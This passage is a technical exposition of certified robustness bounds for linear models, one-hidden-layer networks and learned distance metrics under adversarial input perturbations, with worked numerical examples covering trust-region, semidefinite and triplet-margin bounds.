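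spectral bound = (‖r‖ + εσmax(W))²

For W = diag(3, 1), r = (3, 2) and ε = 0.5, the clean loss is 9 + 4 = 13 and the spectral bound is (3.606 + 1.5)² = 26.07. The exact worst case, derived below, is 24.40.

The bound is tight when both inequalities hold with equality for the same δ. Equality in the second requires δ to point along a top right singular vector, the input direction that W stretches most. Wδ then points along the matching left singular vector, and equality in the triangle inequality requires r, if nonzero, to point the same way. So the spectral bound is tight exactly when r is zero or aligned with a top left singular vector, which for W = diag(3, 1) is the first output axis. Turning r from the first axis to the second, with the clean loss held at 13, lowers the exact worst case from 26.07 to 16.88 but leaves the spectral bound unchanged.

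The bound is never more than twice the exact value. The attacker can step a distance ε along the top right singular vector in either direction. The two resulting losses average ‖r‖² + ε²σmax², so at least one of them is that large. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² for any two numbers,

‖r‖² + ε²σmax² ≤ adversarial loss ≤ (‖r‖ + εσmax)² ≤ 2‖r‖² + 2ε²σmax²

*Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) uses the last expression as its bound for linear reconstruction methods. The bound equals 30.5 in the example. It is looser than the spectral bound unless ‖r‖ = εσmax, but it separates the clean error from the attacker's contribution, so it is easier to average over data.

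Robust least squares, where the adversary changes the matrix W instead of the input, has a similar formula that is always tight. *Perturbation-Based Regularization for Signal Estimation in Linear Discrete Ill-posed Problems* (2016) minimises the worst-case residual over all matrix changes with spectral norm at most a given ρ. The worst residual has length exactly ‖r‖ + ρ‖x‖, because the adversary can always choose a matrix change that sends x in the direction of r. An input perturbation δ is instead multiplied by the fixed matrix W, so it may change the residual very little in that direction.

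### The exact worst case as a trust-region problem

Maximising ‖r + Wδ‖² over a ball is a nonconvex problem, since it asks for the highest point of a bowl-shaped function. It is nevertheless a well-understood one. Trust-region methods in numerical optimisation repeatedly minimise a quadratic approximation of a function inside a ball where they trust the approximation. Al Daas and Gould (2025), in *Extended-Krylov-subspace methods for trust-region and norm-regularization subproblems*, give the standard conditions for a solution. Applied to the attacker's problem, they say that δ is a worst perturbation if there is a number ν such that

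(νI − WᵀW)δ = Wᵀr, with ν ≥ σmax(W)² and ‖δ‖ = ε

The equation means that the gradient of the loss points straight out of the ball at the worst perturbation, with ν as the constant of proportionality. The condition on ν distinguishes the global maximum from other points where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, so anyone can check a proposed solution without repeating the search. *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms* (2026) notes that nonconvex problems rarely have such a checkable certificate.

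The eigenvectors of WᵀW turn the vector equation into an equation in ν alone. These are the right singular vectors of W, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values σᵢ². Let cᵢ be the component of r along the i-th left singular vector. In these coordinates the components of δ separate, and the length condition becomes

δᵢ = σᵢcᵢ/(ν − σᵢ²), and Σ σᵢ²cᵢ²/(ν − σᵢ²)² = ε²

If r has a nonzero component along a top left singular vector, the sum falls steadily from infinity to zero as ν rises from σmax² to infinity. It therefore equals ε² at exactly one value of ν, which bisection or Newton's method finds quickly. This value lies between σmax² and σmax² + ‖Wᵀr‖/ε, so the search range is known.

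For the example, Wᵀr = (9, 2), and the equation is

81/(ν − 9)² + 4/(ν − 1)² = 0.25

Its solution is ν ≈ 27.21, which gives δ ≈ (0.494, 0.076). The errors grow from (3, 2) to about (4.482, 2.076), and the worst-case loss is 24.40. The attacker uses almost the whole budget on the first coordinate, where both the stretching and the existing error are larger.

The problem is equivalent to a convex one. As *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains, the sign of each component of the solution in the eigenbasis is known in advance. Here δᵢ has the same sign as cᵢ, since any other choice would reduce the loss. Using the squares δᵢ² as the unknowns then gives the convex problem, which standard software can solve.

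### An upper bound from any value of ν

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, prove an equivalent formula that suits certification better:

adversarial loss = min over ν ≥ σmax² of νε² + Σ cᵢ²/(1 − σᵢ²/ν)

The sum runs over all output directions, with σᵢ = 0 for those that W cannot reach. The formula comes from adding ν(ε² − ‖δ‖²) to the loss. The added term is never negative for a permitted δ, so the new expression is at least as large as the loss. When ν exceeds σmax², the new expression has a finite maximum over all δ of any length, and that maximum is the expression in the formula. Every such ν therefore gives a certified bound, even if the solver stops early or picks a poor value. In the example, ν = 30 gives a bound of 24.50.

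Setting ν = σmax² + ‖Wᵀr‖/ε requires no search and always gives a bound at least as good as the spectral one. In the example, this bound is 24.404. A single attack step of length ε in the direction Wᵀr, the gradient of the clean loss, raises the loss to 24.375, so the worst-case loss lies between two values that differ by about 0.03. *Shared-Donor Inference for Fixed-Set Heterogeneity in Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* (2026), an econometrics paper that needs extreme values of a quadratic over a ball, uses the difference between two such bounds as its certificate.

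| Calculation for W = diag(3, 1), r = (3, 2), ε = 0.5 | Squared loss |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 13 |
| Attack along the top right singular vector | 24.250 |
| Attack along Wᵀr | 24.375 |
| Exact worst case | 24.403 |
| Bound at ν = σmax² + ‖Wᵀr‖/ε | 24.404 |
| Spectral bound | 26.067 |
| Frobenius bound | 26.902 |
| 2‖r‖² + 2ε²σmax² | 30.500 |

When many test inputs share the same W, its singular value decomposition only has to be computed once, and each input then needs only its components cᵢ and a one-variable search. For matrices too large to decompose, Al Daas and Gould use the fact that the solutions for all budgets lie close to a small subspace. Their method builds such a subspace from a single matrix factorisation and solves the smaller problem within it. In four test problems with 10,000 unknowns, 35 to 38 directions were enough to represent the solutions at every value of ν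 they tried, up to a relative precision of 10⁻¹⁵.

### The hard case

The one-variable equation may have no valid solution when r is orthogonal to every left singular vector for σmax. The term that goes to infinity as ν approaches σmax² is then missing, and the remaining terms may be too small to reach ε². In optimisation, this is called the hard case. For example, with W = diag(3, 1) and ε = 0.5 again, but r = (0, 2), the equation becomes 2/(ν − 1) = 0.5. Its solution, ν = 5, violates the condition ν ≥ 9.

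The remedy is to set ν = σmax² = 9, solve for the components that the equation still determines, and use the rest of the budget along the top right singular vector. Here δ₂ = 2/8 = 0.25, which leaves δ₁ = ±0.433. Both signs give the worst-case loss of 6.75, compared with a clean loss of 4 and a spectral bound of 12.25. The ordinary equation still works for budgets up to 0.25, so the hard case arises only when r has a special direction and ε is large enough.

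Al Daas and Gould note that the hard case has probability zero, so a solver will rarely meet it exactly on generic data. The hard case matters more for attacks. With r = (0, 2), the gradient of the loss at δ = 0 points along the second axis. An attack that starts at zero and follows the gradient never leaves that axis. It converges to δ = (0, 0.5) with a loss of 6.25, which is below the true maximum even though the model is linear. Starting from a random point avoids this problem. The hard case also occurs when a model fits a point perfectly, so that r = 0, but it is harmless there because the worst loss is ε²σmax² and the spectral bound is exact.

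### Spectral or Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals √(Σσᵢ²). It is therefore at least σmax(W), so replacing σmax with ‖W‖_F in either the radius or the squared-loss bound gives a valid but weaker certificate. For diag(3, 1), σmax is 3 and ‖W‖_F is 3.162, and the loss bound rises only from 26.07 to 26.90. For the three-class example, ‖W‖_F is √7 = 2.646, and the certified radius falls from 0.461 to 0.401.

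The two norms are equal when W has a single nonzero singular value. They differ most when all the singular values are equal, in which case the Frobenius norm is the spectral norm times the square root of the number of singular values. With 100 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is ten times the spectral norm, so the radius from the Frobenius norm is a tenth of the radius from the spectral norm. Equal singular values are common in models built for robustness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews layers with semi-orthogonal weights, for which WᵀW or WWᵀ is the identity matrix and the spectral norm is 1. If WWᵀ is the identity, the spectral bound on the squared loss is exact for every r, because every output direction is a top left singular vector.

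The Frobenius norm is a useful quick check because it takes only one pass over the entries of W. The usual iterative methods for σmax approach it from below, so stopping them early does not give a safe upper bound. If the radius certified by the Frobenius norm already exceeds what the application needs, no further computation is necessary. The Frobenius norm is also close to the spectral norm when W is close to rank one, so little is lost by using it. In most other cases, the spectral norm justifies the extra computation.

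The Frobenius norm also determines the average effect of a random perturbation. If δ has length ε and a random direction, the expected value of ‖Wδ‖² is ε²‖W‖_F²/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The norm is a poor guide to attacks because it adds up the stretching in all directions, while an attacker can choose the worst one. In the example, a random perturbation of length 0.5 raises the loss from 13 to 14.25 on average, while the worst perturbation of that length raises it to 24.40.

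### Linear inverse problems

Inverse problems show why large singular values arise in practice. A scanner or camera records a measurement Ax of an unknown signal x, and a reconstruction matrix W maps this measurement to an estimate of x. The attacker perturbs the measurement. If A shrinks the signal by a large factor in some direction, an accurate W has to reverse the shrinking, which also enlarges any perturbation in that direction. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) illustrates this with a diagonal A whose second entry is small. For A = diag(1, 0.1), the exact inverse is diag(1, 10), which reconstructs the signal perfectly from a noiseless measurement. But changing the measurement by a vector of length 0.1 can produce a squared error of 1, which equals the spectral bound because r = 0.

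The most harmful perturbations should therefore lie along directions where A has small singular values. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) also predicts this for learned reconstruction methods, but leaves the question open. For linear reconstruction, the trust-region solution shows that the most harmful perturbation also depends on r. An attacker may put more of the budget into a direction with moderate stretching and a large existing error than into the most stretched direction.

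Burger and colleagues study reconstruction matrices that multiply the i-th singular component of the measurement by a coefficient gᵢ, so σmax(W) is the largest |gᵢ|. In an idealised problem with infinitely many components, the singular values of A tend to zero, so the exact inverse has unbounded coefficients and infinite adversarial loss for every positive ε. Adversarial training over the coefficients always has a solution with bounded gᵢ, whose worst-case error tends to zero as ε does. They find no closed formula for this solution under an ℓ2 budget.

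If the attacker instead has a separate budget ε for each singular component, the best coefficient for a component with singular value sᵢ of A is the exact inverse 1/sᵢ, as long as ε/sᵢ is at most the average absolute size of the signal in that component. The coefficient is zero once ε/sᵢ reaches a second, higher threshold, and it lies between 0 and 1/sᵢ in the narrow range between the two thresholds. For a Gaussian signal component, the thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25 times its standard deviation. Robust reconstruction in this setting mostly means inverting the reliable components fully and discarding the others.

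Averaging over data is the main obstacle under an ℓ2 budget, because the best ν differs between inputs. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) notes that the average adversarial loss of a linear estimator has no closed form, and bounds it above and below using the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Krainovic and colleagues solve the problem exactly for removing Gaussian noise from a signal in a known high-dimensional subspace. The best symmetric W projects the measurement onto the subspace and multiplies it by a factor below 1. Its nonzero singular values are all equal, so the spectral bound is tight for errors within the subspace, which makes the problem solvable.

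Their formula shows how much robustness increases the ordinary loss in this case. With signal energy 1, noise energy 0.16 inside the subspace and ε = 0.5, the best factor falls from 0.86 without an attacker to 0.68 with one. This change lowers the worst-case loss from 0.64 to 0.58 but raises the ordinary loss from 0.138 to 0.176. Once ε² reaches the signal energy, the attacker can cancel the signal, so the best estimate is zero.

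Krainovic and colleagues also prove that jittering, which adds random Gaussian noise to the measurements during training, finds the same optimal matrix at the right noise level. For other inverse problems, whose singular values differ, jittering is generally suboptimal, though the gap in their simulations was small. A likely reason is that random noise adds a multiple of ‖W‖_F² to the expected loss, which penalises every singular value, whereas the attacker concentrates on the directions with the most stretching and error. This difference disappears when all the singular values are equal.

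## Perturbations limited per coordinate: bounds from a largest eigenvalue

Attacks on images usually limit each pixel separately, so the budget ε is an ℓ∞ budget and δ lies in a cube. To get a bound from singular values, one must enclose the cube in a ball. The ball needs a radius of √d·ε to reach the corners, and this radius replaces ε in every ℓ2 bound. Similarly, an ℓ2 certified radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, √d is 28.

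Enclosing the cube in a ball loosens the bound only slightly if the direction that W stretches most points towards a corner of the cube, meaning that the direction's entries all have about the same magnitude. If the output depends on only one pixel, changing the other 783 doesn't help the attacker, but the ball permits a change of 28ε in that pixel rather than ε. The bound on the output's shift is then 28 times too large, and for r = 0 the bound on the squared loss is 784 times too large.

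A linear classifier's decision does not need the eigenvalue bound, because the gap between two classes is a single linear output, and the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their rows gives the exact ℓ∞ radius. In the three-class example with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the nearest rival scores 1.5 lower and the row difference has ℓ1 norm 3, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. Dividing the exact ℓ2 radius by √2 gives 0.474. The squared loss of several outputs is harder to bound, because one perturbation has to maximize the total over all of them.

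### Why the exact maximum is hard

With all but one coordinate of δ fixed, the squared loss is convex in the remaining coordinate, so it is largest at one of that coordinate's two limits. Some worst perturbation therefore lies at a corner of the cube. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) uses this argument for quadratics in general. For W = diag(3, 1), r = (3, 2) and ε = 0.5 per coordinate, the worst corner is (0.5, 0.5), where the errors grow to (4.5, 2.5) and the adversarial loss is 20.25 + 6.25 = 26.5. This corner is easy to find because a diagonal W lets the attacker choose each sign separately. In general, the best sign for one coordinate depends on the others, and a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ corners.

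Raghunathan and colleagues point out the likeness to MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The worst-case loss of a linear model can encode any MAXCUT problem. In this encoding, W has one row per edge, with a 1 in one endpoint's column, a −1 in the other's and zeros elsewhere, and r = 0 and ε = 1. Each corner of the cube labels every node +1 or −1. An edge contributes (δᵢ − δⱼ)² to the loss, which is 4 if its endpoints have different labels and 0 otherwise, so the adversarial loss is four times the size of the largest cut.

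MAXCUT is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for computing every worst-case squared loss over a cube would also solve many problems that have no known fast algorithm. Small cases are still easy to solve. In a triangle, for example, any split cuts at most two of the three edges, so the adversarial loss is 8.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Write δ = εt, so that every tᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and form the vector y = (1, t₁, …, t_d). The loss is then yᵀQy, where Q has ‖r‖² in its top left corner, εWᵀr along the rest of the first row and column, and ε²WᵀW in the remaining block. In the example,

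Q = [13, 4.5, 1; 4.5, 2.25, 0; 1, 0, 0.25]

with semicolons between the rows. The entries add up to 26.5, which is the loss at t = (1, 1).

The loss is also the sum of QᵢⱼPᵢⱼ over all entries, where P = yyᵀ is the matrix of products yᵢyⱼ. Any such P is positive semidefinite, has no diagonal entry above 1, and has rank one. The rank condition is the only one that makes the problem nonconvex. Without it, the problem becomes

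semidefinite bound = max of Σ QᵢⱼPᵢⱼ over positive semidefinite P with every Pᵢᵢ ≤ 1

Solvers can compute this maximum to any precision in polynomial time. It is a certified bound because dropping a condition only adds candidates, which cannot lower the maximum.

The relaxation replaces each number yᵢ with a vector of length at most 1 in a space of many dimensions, and each product yᵢyⱼ with the inner product of two vectors. For the triangle, each edge contributes 3 when the three vectors are at 120° to each other, so the semidefinite bound is 9, while the true value is 8.

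In the two-coordinate example, the relaxation is exact. No entry of a permitted P exceeds 1, and Q has no negative entries, so the sum cannot exceed 26.5. The same argument works whenever reversing the signs of some coordinates makes every off-diagonal entry of Q non-negative. It fails for the triangle, whose three off-diagonal entries are all −1. Reversing a coordinate changes the sign of two of them, so the number of negative entries stays odd and cannot reach zero.

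Yurii Nesterov proved in 1998 that for a convex quadratic, which the squared loss always is, the semidefinite bound is at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the exact maximum in any dimension. No smaller constant works for all dimensions, but *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (Hildebrand, 2021) proves a smaller one when the optimal P has low rank. At rank one the relaxation is exact. For matrices of size 3 to 5, the constant is at most π²/8 ≈ 1.23, and the triangle's ratio is 9/8. The ratio of the spectral bound to the exact maximum can grow in proportion to d.

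The relaxation also supplies an attack, which draws a random direction and sets each yᵢ to +1 if its arrow has a positive component along that direction and to −1 otherwise. The average loss of the resulting corners is at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the semidefinite bound. Goemans and Williamson invented this rounding for MAXCUT in 1995, and *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) credits Nesterov with extending it to convex quadratics. For the triangle, every random direction gives two of the yᵢ one sign and the third the other, so the attack always reaches the true maximum of 8.

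### A valid bound from every choice of c

One can bound the loss without solving the semidefinite program at all. Choose any numbers c = (c₀, …, c_d) and split the loss into two parts:

yᵀQy = yᵀ(Q − diag(c))y + Σ cᵢyᵢ²

The vector y has D = d + 1 entries, none above 1 in magnitude, so its squared length is at most D. The first part is therefore at most D times the largest eigenvalue of Q − diag(c), or at most zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Each yᵢ² lies between 0 and 1, so the second part is at most the sum of the positive cᵢ. Together,

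adversarial loss ≤ D·λmax⁺(Q − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

where λmax⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative. The argument assumes nothing about c, so a poor choice loosens the bound but can't invalidate it. Raghunathan and colleagues show that the lowest value over all c equals the semidefinite bound. This is the dual form of the program. It is convex in c, so gradient methods can search for the minimum and stop at any time.

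In the example, the best c is the vector of row sums of Q, (18.5, 6.75, 1.25). The largest eigenvalue of Q − diag(c) is then zero, and the bound is 18.5 + 6.75 + 1.25 = 26.5. If Q has negative entries, setting c to the row sums of the absolute values |Qᵢⱼ| still makes the eigenvalue term zero, so the sum of all |Qᵢⱼ| is a certified bound that needs no eigenvalue computation. For the triangle, this bound is 12, well above the semidefinite bound of 9.

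| Calculation for W = diag(3, 1), r = (3, 2), ε = 0.5 per coordinate | Squared loss |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 13 |
| Exact worst case | 26.5 |
| Dual bound, c = (18.5, 6.75, 1.25) | 26.5 |
| Dual bound, c = (18, 7, 1) | 26.54 |
| Exact worst case over the enclosing disc | 30.42 |
| Spectral bound on the enclosing disc | 32.80 |
| Frobenius bound on the enclosing disc | 34.12 |
| Dual bound, c = (0, 0, 0) | 44.09 |

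The enclosing disc has radius 0.707, and the worst perturbation inside it changes the first coordinate by 0.70, which the real attacker is not allowed to do. The trust-region solution for this disc is a dual bound in which every coordinate of t has the same cᵢ, here c = (19.50, 5.46, 5.46). The semidefinite bound allows a different cᵢ for each coordinate, so it is never above the exact worst case over the enclosing ball, and therefore never above the spectral bound.

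### The 2018 certified defence

Raghunathan and colleagues used this kind of bound to certify neural networks with one hidden layer. They started from the exact ℓ1-norm result for linear classifiers. For a nonlinear classifier, let f be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Adding up the changes in f along the straight line from x to x + δ shows that f rises by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient anywhere in the cube. The gradient at x alone does not bound this rise. Some earlier defences made that gradient small at the training points but left sharp curvature nearby, which stronger attacks exploited.

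For a network with hidden weights W, the score difference is f(x) = v·σ(Wx). Here v is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each hidden unit separately. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slopes of σ at the hidden units. For the common ReLU activation, max(0, a), every slope is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not an input in the cube produces it. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector t in the cube [−1, 1]^d, so the task becomes

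max of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s over t in [−1, 1]^d and s in [0, 1]^m

where m is the number of hidden units. This is again a quadratic over a cube, after a shift of s, and the same relaxation bounds it. The matrix has size D = d + m + 1, or 1,285 for an MNIST network with 500 hidden units.

The quadratic is bilinear (linear in t for fixed s and in s for fixed t) but not convex, so Nesterov's constant does not apply. For bilinear forms over cubes, *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) bounds the ratio by π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.78, so the relaxation adds at most 78% to the penalty. Letting the slopes vary freely can add far more, because f may be nearly flat around every real image and still have a steep gradient for some combination of slopes that no image produces.

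The experiment compared the semidefinite bound with two simpler ones. The spectral bound limits the rise in f to ε√d·σmax(W)·‖v‖₂, and the Frobenius bound replaces σmax(W) with ‖W‖_F. The semidefinite bound was tighter than both on all five networks, but it was still too loose to be useful on networks trained in other ways.

The dual form made it possible to train with the bound, since solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be far too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues added the dual expression to the classification loss and used gradient descent to adjust c together with the weights. Each step then needs only the leading eigenvector of a matrix for each pair of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and they updated nine pairs per step to save time. Because every c gives a valid bound, the current value of the penalty was a certificate throughout training, and it came close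 to the value from solving the programs fully. Solving them fully took about ten minutes per pair, or eight hours per network, but the result applied to every test image because the penalty does not depend on x.

The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST test images. At ε = 0.1, its error was about 15% under projected gradient descent, and its certified error was 35%. A network of the same size trained adversarially had a lower error under attack, 11%, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far higher. Wong and Kolter, whose certificate solves a linear program for each input, supplied another network of the same architecture for comparison.

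| Network, at ε = 0.1 | Error under attack | Semidefinite certificate | Linear-programming certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate is nearly useless on the network not trained for it, even though both networks resist attacks fairly well. A high certified error may therefore be due more to a mismatch between the network and the certificate than to a weakness in the network.

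### Norm penalties and ℓ2 robustness

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained one network with a penalty on spectral norms and another with a penalty on Frobenius norms. Both networks made more errors under the ℓ∞ attack than the semidefinite-trained network could make under any attack. The team had tuned the strength of each penalty against the attack at ε = 0.1, so this is good evidence that such penalties are a poor defence against ℓ∞ perturbations of that size. The √d factor partly explains the result. A penalty on σmax(W) treats all perturbations of the same Euclidean length alike, but an ℓ∞ attacker can go 28 times further towards a corner than along a single pixel.

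The experiment did not include ℓ2 attacks, so it provides very little evidence about them. A change of 0.1 in every pixel has Euclidean length 2.8, and a network could fail against that change even if it withstood every perturbation of length 1. Results with a mild penalty also do not show what spectral norms can achieve when the training objective depends on them more directly. Brau and colleagues stress that a known Lipschitz constant gives useful certificates only if training also produces large margins.

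*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports about 95% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 for networks that meet both conditions, using a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 guarantees robustness only within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.011.

Semidefinite programs can also tighten ℓ2 certificates. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, penalise a semidefinite bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer. They start from a trained network and fix its output weights and the set of data points on which each hidden unit is active. The remaining problem is convex, and its solution is at least as good on the penalised objective as the starting network.

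The √d loss, where d is the input dimension, also occurs in reverse, when a method designed for cubes has to enclose an ℓ2 ball in a cube. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this enclosure. For a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, its bound can be up to √d times tighter than that of ordinary bound propagation. The method scales to networks with 65,000 neurons.

### What replaced the 2018 numbers

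Within a few months, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) improved on the 35% bound in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. For the same trained network, they certified an error of at most 20% on 1,000 test images, compared with 15% under attack. About three quarters of the original gap between attack and certificate therefore came from a loose proof.

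The new method solves a separate semidefinite program for each input and wrong class. It describes a ReLU unit with input a and output z by the conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0, which together force z = max(0, a). The slopes therefore can't vary independently of the input, as they could in the first method. The certificate also worked on networks not trained for it. For one of these, a four-layer network with adversarial training, it proved an error of at most 18%, while linear programming gave no nontrivial bound. Computation took about 25 minutes per image.

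Computation time is still the main obstacle. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tested a network with the 2018 architecture and regulariser at ε = 0.1. The per-input semidefinite program certified 86.15% of images, close to the 90% that survived an attack, but took 329 minutes per image on their six-core machine. Their faster relaxation requires only selected 2 × 2 blocks of P to be positive semidefinite, and it certified 52.31% in about 19 seconds per image. Linear programming certified 12.31%. Using the semidefinite program only for the wrong classes that faster methods could not rule out still certified 86.15% and cut the average time to 71 minutes.

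*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) saves time by handling all wrong classes in a single semidefinite program. On a dataset with 100 classes, the method certified 121 of 139 correctly classified images at ε = 0.001, taking about 35 minutes per image. An earlier method that handles one class at a time needed almost 26 hours for a single image.

Better training has reduced error rates even more than better proofs have. At the same ε of 0.1 on MNIST, Melis and colleagues report a clean error of 0.75% and a certified error of 1.47% with a seven-layer convolutional network. Their training objective bounds the outputs by interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. These bounds are looser than those from a linear or semidefinite relaxation, but training with tighter relaxations has consistently given worse results,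 perhaps because they make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. After training, a slower, exact verifier certifies the network. The semidefinite bound is better suited to linear models, where yᵀQy is the loss itself and the factor of π/2 limits how loose the certificate can be.

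## Learned distances: worst-case pair and triplet losses

A Mahalanobis distance d_M(x, x′) = ‖L(x − x′)‖² is the squared length of a linear map's output. If an attacker adds δ to x, the output becomes L(x − x′) + Lδ, so the distance has the same form as the squared loss of a linear model with W = L and r = L(x − x′). A loss on pairs therefore has the same bounds as that squared loss, and they can be equally loose. A triplet loss compares two distances. If only x moves, their difference is linear in δ, so the worst case has an exact formula.

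### Pairs

By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length at most ε changes the unsquared distance √d_M by at most ε√λmax(M). Squaring gives a bound on each side:

max(0, √d_M(x, x′) − ε√λmax(M))² ≤ d_M(x + δ, x′) ≤ (√d_M(x, x′) + ε√λmax(M))²

Both bounds are tight when x − x′ points along a top eigenvector of M. They are not tight for x = (0, 0), n = (1, 2), M = diag(9, 1) and ε = 0.5. The distance is then 13, and the bounds put the perturbed distance between 4.43 and 26.07, while the true range is 5.87 to 24.40. The upper end of the true range is the trust-region maximum already computed for W = diag(3, 1) and r = (3, 2), and the lower end is the minimum of a convex problem.

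If the attacker moves both points, by δ and δ′, only the difference δ − δ′ matters. It can be any vector of length up to 2ε, so 2ε replaces ε in both bounds. In the example, the range widens to [0.37, 43.63].

The contrastive loss is a common pair loss. It charges d_M for a similar pair and max(0, m − √d_M)² for a dissimilar pair, where m is a chosen separation. The attacker raises the first by pushing the points apart and the second by pulling them together, so the certified bounds are

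similar pair: (√d_M + ε√λmax(M))²

dissimilar pair: max(0, m − √d_M + ε√λmax(M))², or m² if that is smaller

Let p = (0, 1) be similar to x, let n be dissimilar to x, and set m = 4. Without perturbation, the loss is 1 for p and 0.16 for n. At ε = 0.5, the worst-case loss for p is 3.375, and the bound is 6.25. For n, the worst-case loss is 2.48, and the bound is 3.59. The bound for p is especially loose because x − p lies along the second axis, which M stretches least.

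The same substitution works for many other pair losses. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (2012) writes a large family of them as g(y(1 − d_M)), with y = 1 for a same-class pair and y = −1 otherwise. If g is nonincreasing, we use the upper bound on d_M for same-class pairs and the lower bound for the rest. That paper uses "robustness" differently, to mean that a learning algorithm gives similar losses to pairs that lie close together.

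Some systems decide from a single pair, for example by accepting a face as a match if d_M is below a threshold t. The decision has a certified radius of |√t − √d_M|/√λmax(M). For the pair x and p with t = 4, the radius is 1/3, while the shortest perturbation that changes the decision has length 0.565.

### Triplets: the quadratic terms cancel

Now let the attacker perturb x while p and n stay fixed. Expanding the two distances gives

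d_M(x + δ, p) = d_M(x, p) + 2δᵀM(x − p) + δᵀMδ

d_M(x + δ, n) = d_M(x, n) + 2δᵀM(x − n) + δᵀMδ

The quadratic term δᵀMδ is the same in both lines, so it disappears from the difference:

d_M(x + δ, n) − d_M(x + δ, p) = d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p) − 2δᵀM(n − p)

The distance margin is therefore the score of a linear model with one output, whose weight vector is −2M(n − p). Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker can lower it by exactly 2ε‖M(n − p)‖. The worst-case hinge loss is

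max(0, 1 + d_M(x, p) − d_M(x, n) + 2ε‖M(n − p)‖)

and x stays closer to p than to n for every perturbation shorter than

exact radius = (d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p))/(2‖M(n − p)‖)

If x is already closer to n, the radius is zero. Wang and colleagues derived this radius from a dual problem in 2020, and Yang and colleagues derived it independently that year with a Lagrange multiplier. Other losses that fall as the distance margin grows work the same way.

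The formula is exact for one triplet. Training sets usually contain many triplets with the same x, and the δ that is worst for one may be harmless for another, so averaging the separate worst cases gives a certified but possibly loose bound on the worst average loss.

The points equally far from p and n in the learned distance form a hyperplane in the input space, perpendicular to M(n − p). The shortest way from x to the boundary is therefore a step δ = s·M(n − p). Setting the perturbed distance margin to zero fixes s, and the nearest boundary point is

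x + (d_M(x, n) − d_M(x, p))/(2‖M(n − p)‖²) · M(n − p)

Yang and colleagues call this the support point. For the triplet x = (0, 0), p = (0, 1), n = (1, 2) with M = diag(9, 1), the squared distances from x to p and n are 1 and 13, and M(n − p) is (9, 1). The support point is (0.659, 0.073), at squared distance 4.76 from both p and n. The attacker moves almost entirely along the first axis, even though n lies mostly in the direction of the second.

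### Why a larger distance margin can go with a smaller radius

Under the Euclidean distance (M = I), the same triplet has a distance margin of 5 − 1 = 4 and a radius of 4/(2√2) = 1.414. Changing to M = diag(9, 1) triples the distance margin to 12, but ‖M(n − p)‖ grows more than sixfold, from 1.414 to 9.055, so the radius falls from 1.414 to 0.663.

Under the metric diag(a, 1), where a is the weight on the first coordinate, the distance margin is a + 3, which grows without limit as a increases. But the radius is (a + 3)/(2√(a² + 1)), which peaks at 1.581 when a = 1/3 and then falls towards 0.5. The midpoint of p and n, (0.5, 1.5), is equally far from both under every metric, so the boundary always passes through it. Raising a rotates the boundary about this point towards the vertical line half a unit from x.

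No metric can therefore give a triplet a radius larger than the Euclidean distance from x to the midpoint of p and n. This upper bound is 1.581 in the example. A metric attains it when M(n − p) points in the direction from x to the midpoint.

The eigenvalues of M do not determine the radius either. The metric diag(1, 9) has the same eigenvalues as diag(9, 1), but it puts the larger weight on the second coordinate. This gives a distance margin of 28 and a radius of 1.546, slightly larger than the radius under Euclidean distance. *Toward Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the radius as depending on both the distance margin and the correlation between the metric and the triplet.

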